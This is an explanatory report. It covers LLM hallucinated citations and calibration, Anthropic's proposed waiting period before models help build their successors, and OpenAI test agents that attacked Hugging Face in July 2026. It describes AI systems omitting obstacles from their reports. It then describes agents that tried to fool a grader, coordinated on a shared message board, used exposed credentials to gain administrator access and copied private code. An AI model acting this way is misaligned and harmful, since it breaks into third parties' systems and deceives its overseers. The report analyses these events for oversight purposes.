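Scientific papers allow better estimates of how often people cite sources that do not exist. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented ones appeared in 2025. Even if all 111 million dated from that year, this would be one in 755. An audit in *The Lancet* found a much lower rate, with 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. It covered only biomedical papers, went back to 2023, and counted a reference as fabricated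 only if its title appeared in none of four large databases. Both audits found a sharp rise. The biomedical papers went from about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

Sources that do not support a claim seem much more common, though researchers have measured them per answer or per statement, not per reference. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools that search real case law before answering. They found that 17% to 33% of answers were hallucinated, meaning that the answer was wrong or its source did not support it. Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers from GPT-4o with web search and found that the cited sources did not support about 30% of the statements. Both studies tested models from 2024, and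 newer ones probably do better. Still, searching helps a model find a real source but does not ensure that the model describes it correctly.

Lawyers have little excuse for not checking citations, given the inequality Δp × L > C. Looking up a citation takes a minute, or about $5 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If an invented case would cost her $10,000, looking it up is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is invented exceeds one in 2,000. Reading the case takes half an hour, or $150 of her time, which is worthwhile if the chance of a misdescription that would cost her the same $10,000 exceeds 1.5%.

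### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. So the model never saw about 20% of the birthdays it might have to state. When asked for one of these, it still supplies a date, because it has learned that a date follows the words "was born on". Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

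Their general result compares writing with judging. Give the model a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and use the probability it assigns to each to decide which are valid. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can judge no better than a coin toss, so the first term is close to 100%. The corrections are small, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

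This fits birthdays better than court cases. Lawyers cite important decisions repeatedly, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges the same puzzle for books and articles and suggests that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database. Legal citations also share a rigid format, which makes a fake easy to produce. Theorists also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth beyond the training documents, so it would count a correct statement missing from them as a hallucination.

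Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. If a model is 10% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.1 points for guessing and zero for saying "I don't know", so it should always guess. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models, and they advertise the results.

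On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with confidence p then expects

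p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version has it right.) If the model is 60% confident, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy, the same answer is worth 0.6 and the model should guess.

School examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question and build it into the tests developers already care about, rather than add another hallucination test that few people look at.

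In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows the results in percent when the questions did not mention any penalty. The wrong-answer rates are calculated from two published scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
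|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

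Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when they lost 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, so they would have done better by never answering. The questions were trivia chosen to be hard, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a legal research tool assigns a confidence level to each of 200 citations, and a librarian checks them all to see how well calibrated the tool is.

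| Stated confidence | Citations | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 83 | 83% | 12 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the citations:

0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.5 percentage points

The tool is overconfident where it matters most, on citations that a lawyer might not check. A lawyer who doesn't check 100 citations marked 95% likely to be correct would expect 5 of them to be faulty, but 17 are.

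A low calibration error does not make a tool useful. Of the 200 citations, 149 are correct, so a tool that marked every citation "74.5%" would have no calibration error but would not help the lawyer decide which ones to check first. A useful tool must also report higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination. Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

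### Where a confidence figure can come from

Developers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. This takes almost no extra computation and works well when a freshly pretrained model answers multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers. In free text, the probability also spreads over different wordings. A model may give "Paris" 50% and "It's Paris" 45%, so either figure alone understates its confidence in the correct answer.

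Users can ask the model how confident it is, but the results vary a lot. In the trivia part of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), most chatbots overestimated how well they would do, though one Claude model underestimated how well it would do. The two Claude models had smaller calibration errors than the human participants, and Gemini had larger ones. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (January 2026) found worse results on medical questions. ChatGPT-5 did well on the questions, but its stated confidence had a correlation of −0.09 with whether it was right, which is statistically no different from zero. The correlation for Gemini 2.5 was −0.07. A doctor could not have used either model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

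Another method is to ask the same question several times. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its answers tend to be arbitrary and so contradict one another. Software can group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. But ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that has learned a popular misconception will give the same wrong answer each time.

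Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a guarantee. Suppose a firm has 99 past questions with known answers and wants to be right 90% of the time:

1. For each past question, it records how poorly the correct answer scored, for example one minus the probability the model gave it.
2. It sorts the 99 numbers from low to high and takes the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, it lists every candidate answer whose number is at or below the cut-off.

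If the new question comes from the same mix as the old ones, the list will contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. A bad model produces longer lists. If the list has more than one entry, the system can pass the question to a person.

But the guarantee is an average across all questions, so a tool could meet it while being right 95% of the time on contract law and 50% on maritime law, if maritime questions are rare. The 90% rate is also not guaranteed for questions where the list has a single entry, which are the ones nobody would check. And a legal brief has no short list of candidate answers.

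For citations, I would rank none of these above a database lookup.

### What people do with the information

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then varied the explanations' wording, from "I am sure" to "I am not sure". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and spotted wrong answers more reliably.

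While this experiment measured beliefs, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied decisions. They asked 404 people to answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant, so small changes in wording seem to matter.

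Expressing more uncertainty does not always help a model's users. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) divided 156 people into six groups, each of which saw either a more or a less accurate model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. People trusted the model most and performed best when it expressed medium uncertainty. Each group had only about 26 people, so the result needs to be replicated.

People also need a way to act on a warning. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's confidence led people to rely on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but it didn't make their final predictions more accurate. When the AI was unsure, they had little to add. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, by contrast, knew what the caller had said, and a lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case.

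### The warning in *State v. Loomis*

For ten years, Wisconsin has attached a warning to the output of a sentencing algorithm called COMPAS. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the rating violated due process because the software's maker kept its method secret.

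In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but required any report containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to the judge. The warning must state that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies suggest the software rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also state that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. Judges may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

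Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings on 878 American laypeople, who decided whether to grant bail in fifty past cases. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Plainer language made no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the software was. Only strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, made people follow the software significantly less. Even then, people ignored the software more often when it was closer to the truth.

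Judges might react differently, and sentencing is not bail. But the warning will probably help little because it is the same for every defendant, so a judge can't use it to determine whether Loomis's score is more doubtful than another defendant's. A statement such as "of 100 people in Wisconsin with this score, 45 were arrested again within two years" would at least give the judge a number to weigh. That figure is invented, and a real one would require the local validation study that the court noted was missing.

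### Leaving out what went wrong

An agent's uncertainty is often about its own work. Suppose an agent has to check 30 citations but cannot open the file containing five of them. Telling the user which five it could not check matters far more than giving her a confidence percentage for the other 25.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that in two alignment tests its two new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests the new models scored about the same, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

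Kalai's argument offers one possible explanation. If graders reward a finished report and give nothing for "I could not open the file", training will favour reports that look finished. We can only guess whether that happened here. Either way, the finding means disclosure can get worse while a model's other behaviour improves, so developers have to test it separately. An agent that doesn't report obstacles can also leave its operators without the evidence they would need to halt it.

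### Too little disclosure and too much

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Companies can point to it when something goes wrong, but like the *Loomis* warning, it does not identify which results are doubtful. If a paralegal had 100 citations, ten of them faulty, and time to read 20 cases, she would catch two faulty ones on average by picking at random. A notice that "some citations may be wrong" would not change that. If the tool marked its 20 most doubtful citations and eight of the faulty ones were among them, she would catch eight by reading those.

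The table of four models allows a rough test of the opposite complaint, that models which hedge everything become useless. The safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers by 10 points and its wrong answers by 19, so it was worth having if a wrong answer does at least about half (10/19) as much harm as a right answer does good. For the other three models, the required ratio of harm to good is lower. A wrong answer easily does that much harm in law or medicine, but not when someone is brainstorming names for a café. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold stated each time, though they concede that ordinary users rarely state one.

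The market also does not currently reward over-hedging. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the people whose ratings developers use to train models tend to prefer confident answers to uncertain ones.

Liability could instead make companies too cautious, because a company that fears lawsuits may care much more about wrong answers than its users do. If a wrong answer hurts a user as much as a right one helps her, she wants the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the company treats a wrong answer as nine times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. When its confidence falls between those thresholds, the model tells the user to consult a lawyer, which most hurts litigants who turned to a chatbot because they have no lawyer. Courts and regulators could discourage this by asking companies to publish both how often their systems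 decline to answer and how often they are wrong, since it is easy to improve either rate by worsening the other.

Confidence figures also work better for legal questions that have a definite answer, such as whether *Varghese* exists. Whether an old statute covers a new kind of contract may have no definite answer, so it would be unclear what "70%" meant. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, suggests that for such questions a system should set out competing readings side by side, with the passages that support each. He offers no data on whether this helps, but it would at least give a lawyer passages to check and make it harder for her to mistake one reading for settled law.

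## Anthropic's waiting period before new models help build their successors

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed slowing the use of AI models to develop their successors by keeping each new model out of that work for a fixed time. When a model helps develop the next one, its mistakes are hard to find, and the next model may be helping to develop a third before anyone notices them.

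### What Amodei announced

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. The law would require them to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and hold back models whose safety lags behind their abilities. It would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (RSI).

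Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that companies have used models for over many years, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, without any person intervening or understanding the work. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. To draw a line between the two, he proposes a legally required waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities can help build its successor. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

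For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to improve later models' capabilities. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may extend it. The waiting period ends after 14 days even if testers have not finished with the model.

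In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first essay of the series, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing down so that efforts to prevent harm have time to catch up with what models can do. He still rejects a full pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely.

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision, and that it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Research continues during the delay, so it works differently from the waiting period.

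### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models.

Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. They also studied staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the researchers' tentative estimate that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

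If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI help alone raised it to about 1.7, which is slightly less than double. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also describes tasks with clear answers, which may be the ones that AI research improves most easily.

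Staff report far larger gains. Those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. But the staff's estimate and the smaller figure can also both be right. If AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the time. Even infinitely fast help with the same 55% would only raise the pace to 2.2 times, because the other 45% would take as long as before.

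Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is fair, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important part of the case.

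### When the loop amplifies itself

Most of the acceleration so far has come from AI assisting people. An engineer asks a model to write the code for an experiment, the experiment reveals a better training method, and the company uses that method to train a model that is better at writing experiments. Whether this loop keeps accelerating or slows to a stop depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

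Suppose one improvement makes the models 10% better at research, and this leads to r further improvements of the same size. Each of those leads to r more, so the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is less than 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the first improvement eventually leads to a total of two, and with r = 0.9, a total of ten. Progress speeds up for a while and then settles. If r is greater than 1, the sum grows without limit because each round brings more improvement than the last. With r = 1.2, the tenth round alone brings about six improvements.

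The value of r can change, and it falls as researchers use up the easy ideas. The *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* names two other possible bottlenecks, the time it takes to retrain a model from scratch and the computing power needed for experiments. It treats none of the three as decisive and advises companies to watch for early signs that AI is speeding up AI progress.

A doubled pace does not show that r exceeds 1, since a loop with r = 0.5 could also produce a one-off doubling. More worryingly, METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months. METR is tentative about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the report as a sign that full RSI may be less than a year away. His reading extrapolates from a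 trend that is about a year old, and most of the evidence for it is secret.

### What waiting does to the loop

If the first generation of models takes 180 days to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take 180 + 90 + 45 + …, or about 360 days. A thousand generations would also take about 360 days, because the sum never passes 360.

A fixed wait breaks this pattern because it does not shrink along with the research. If all work stops for 14 days after each generation, ten generations take about 500 days. With a 60-day wait, they take about 960. The 14-day wait adds little to the first generation's 180 days of research, but by the tenth generation the research would take only about eight hours, so the wait would account for nearly all of the time.

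Anthropic's older models will keep working during the waiting period. If the new model does research twice as fast as the old one, the old one can do in 14 days what the new one would have done in seven, so the company loses only seven days. Later, when each model generation takes less time to develop, older models could finish one or more generations before the newest model is allowed to help.

The last column of the table allows for this. It assumes that the company always uses the best model that has finished its wait.

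| Wait after each generation | Ten generations if work stops | Ten generations if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | 360 days |
| 14 days | 500 days | 421 days |
| 60 days | 960 days | 576 days |

The shorter wait adds about two months instead of nearly five, and the longer one about seven months instead of twenty. These figures probably exaggerate how much a wait matters late in the process, because real generations will not shrink to eight hours. Training a large model takes weeks of computing however good the research is.

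A more detailed model gives smaller delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that if Anthropic kept up its 14-day rule throughout, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait apply only if it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland puts the effect of the six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he suspects this is a little low.

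In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) estimates that 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days, assuming six more generations of models before people lose control. He admits that this also assumes no progress during the waits, so even his dismissive estimate favors Amodei by overstating the delay.

### Why thresholds drift from the danger

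A waiting period needs a rule for which models are new enough to wait. Suppose the law covers any model at least 5% more capable than its predecessor. A company could train ten in a row, each 3% better than the one before, and none would have to wait, even though the last would be 34% more capable than the model the company started with. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole, if everyone accepted the measure of capability.

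The exemption for safety work requires a second, harder distinction between safety research and capabilities research. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much more useful. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could also improve either safety or capabilities. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides whether a project counts as safety research.

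Any red line in this area has a similar weakness. It must be concrete enough for an inspector to check, but anything she can check is only a proxy for the danger. Suppose a law forbade AI to write more than 90% of a company's code. A company could break the law even if its staff still chose every experiment, or comply by having people write some of the code while AI made the decisions. Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own index, up from under 1% in February. If a law capped that share at 50%, its effect would depend heavily on who defined "leads".

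Researchers disagree about such limits. Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies' work more transparent.

Anthropic has already had a dispute of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. These judgments are consistent, since models should cross an early-warning threshold before they become dangerous. But the dispute means that two well-informed parties could look at the same private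 data and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

### Bans, inspectors and reports

Other proposals would prohibit some of this research or open it to outsiders.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern deep learning, has called for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement. This would cover the far end of Amodei's spectrum but not the middle. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to ban AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input, at least until the government has put safeguards in place. According to Common Dreams, his plan would create a new federal agency, place auditors who report to it in every frontier company, and impose criminal penalties on developers who disable kill switches or logs.

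The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The ban requires a test for superintelligence, so it does not avoid the problem of thresholds. The pause would be easier to enforce, because an inspector can see that a company is training a model without judging how intelligent the model is.

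Embedded evaluators work inside a company and look at its research directly. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company gives evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

An audit of understanding would test the part of Amodei's definition that a waiting period leaves out. An auditor could pick 50 AI-made changes to a training program at random and ask the responsible engineers why each one works. Since an engineer might repeat the model's explanation, the auditor should also ask the engineers to predict what would happen if the change were altered, then run the experiment to check. If engineers predicted 45 results correctly one year and 20 the next, the company would be understanding its own research less well, no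 matter how many people still signed off on it.

RAND, an American research institute, has made proposals for reporting. Reporting alone cannot slow anything down, but it could give an agency the figures it would need to set the length of a waiting period.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Anthropic's voluntary experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Idea for a law, without bill text or a sponsor |
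| Bengio's ban | Public call with no legal force |
| Khanna's temporary ban | Plan announced on 28 September |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced in September |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, under way at Anthropic |
| Audits of understanding | Proposal only |
| RAND's reporting proposals | Recommendations, not binding |

None of the bans looks close to becoming law. In September the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said he hoped any limits on AI would be voluntary. If the Sanders-Casar bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

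Amodei wanted government powers over AI before he proposed his speed limit. In June he called for mandatory tests covering automated research as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Lifland prefers to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research. A cap would also restrict research by older models, which could continue during a waiting period.

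### When a rival is choosing too

A company that waits may let a less careful one overtake it. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Amodei has moved partway toward that position. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, and the 14-day rule drops that condition. But Amodei wants the longer wait of 60 to 90 days to be required of everyone by law.

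Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, analysed this situation in November 2026, asking whether a developer should start recursive self-improvement when a rival is making the same choice. The following example uses invented numbers, not his, to illustrate what the answer can depend on. Getting there first is worth 100 to a developer, losing is worth 20, and holding off is worth 60 to each if both do it. A catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. If both start, each has an even chance of winning. In the lower-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if one developer starts and 50% if both do, because they would rush. In the higher-risk case, those chances are 50% and 70%. The table shows the average value of each choice to the developer making it.

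| Developer's choice | Lower risk, rival waits | Lower risk, rival starts | Higher risk, rival waits | Higher risk, rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 | 14 | 60 | 10 |
| Start | 70 | 30 | 50 | 18 |

In the lower-risk case, a developer does better by starting, whatever its rival does, so both start and get 30 each, although each would have got 60 if both had waited. Promises would not change this result, and even perfect inspection would only reveal that the other side has started, so a penalty is needed. In the higher-risk case, a developer does better by waiting as long as its rival waits, so reliable proof that the rival is waiting might be enough.

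With these payoffs, the change happens when the risk from a single developer passes 40%. Two companies that trust each other completely could therefore still fail to agree on a slowdown because they disagree about the danger. The numbers also partly support Häggström, because in the lower-risk case a developer that waits alone loses out but cuts everyone's chance of catastrophe from 50% to 30%.

An American law could penalise American companies, but not Chinese ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Lifland's estimated delay of 3.5 to 5 months would fit within a six-month lead, leaving 1 to 2.5 months. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer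 than any lead, so he would pause now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

### Checking the wait and paying for it

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it keeps to the 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint and adds that Anthropic has not promised to log which jobs use the new model, or to publish such a log. According to Scientific American, Anthropic itself said, when it floated an international slowdown earlier in the year, that developers would need a credible way to show they had really slowed.

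A log would make compliance fairly easy to check. If 1% of the jobs run on a new model broke the rule, an evaluator who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But she would need a complete log, and would have to recognise capability research that was labelled as safety work.

Tech Trenches also argues that the proposed law favours incumbents. Anthropic, which has just listed its shares in an $81 billion offering, can easily afford evaluators and government tests, while a challenger would have to pay for them with much less money. That worry is reasonable for the testing rules, but the wait itself probably favours challengers. It applies to models significantly more capable than before, so the leader would wait every time, while a company that is catching up might rarely have to.

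Delay would also have drawbacks for everyone else. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and health care. Under a waiting period, a hospital could still use a new model the day the company released it, but the better models that follow would arrive later. As a rough guide, the wait is worthwhile if Δp × L > C, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and C is the loss from delay. If the law postpones AI's benefits by two months, and a catastrophe would forfeit 50 years of them, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 300. Counting the lives that a catastrophe would take makes the required reduction smaller still. Nobody has measured the actual reduction, which must depend on whether anyone uses the time to test the model.

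Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants the law. In October the company was promoting a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on AI risk, whereas Amodei now wants states to be able to go further than federal law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the November essay, proposes testing Anthropic's position by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

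## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

Run limits apply to agents while they work, whereas a waiting period applies between one model and the next. The best-documented case of a run going out of control is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, though they could all install software from a shared internal server. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

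Many of the tasks may be impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on the shared server.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

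Within hours the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they set out to fool the grader. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day agents ran their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind, so the agents could have cheated just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

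The agents copied private source code. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem related to hacking tests.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) points out that this stop depended on a private firm's own defences, not on any system of AI governance.

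Luck may have helped too. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. The remaining agents were still copying source code on 13 July, so cutting them off still mattered.

### How the account changed

OpenAI (2026) first described the incident on 21 July, a day after linking it to its own agents, and said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so the motives overlapped. The researchers did not check these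 classifications in detail, and OpenAI's August report still describes the aim as stealing solutions.

The July post did not mention the message board, which OpenAI disclosed on 5 August at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The post also called the main model "pre-release", and a week later OpenAI clarified that it had never intended to release the model.

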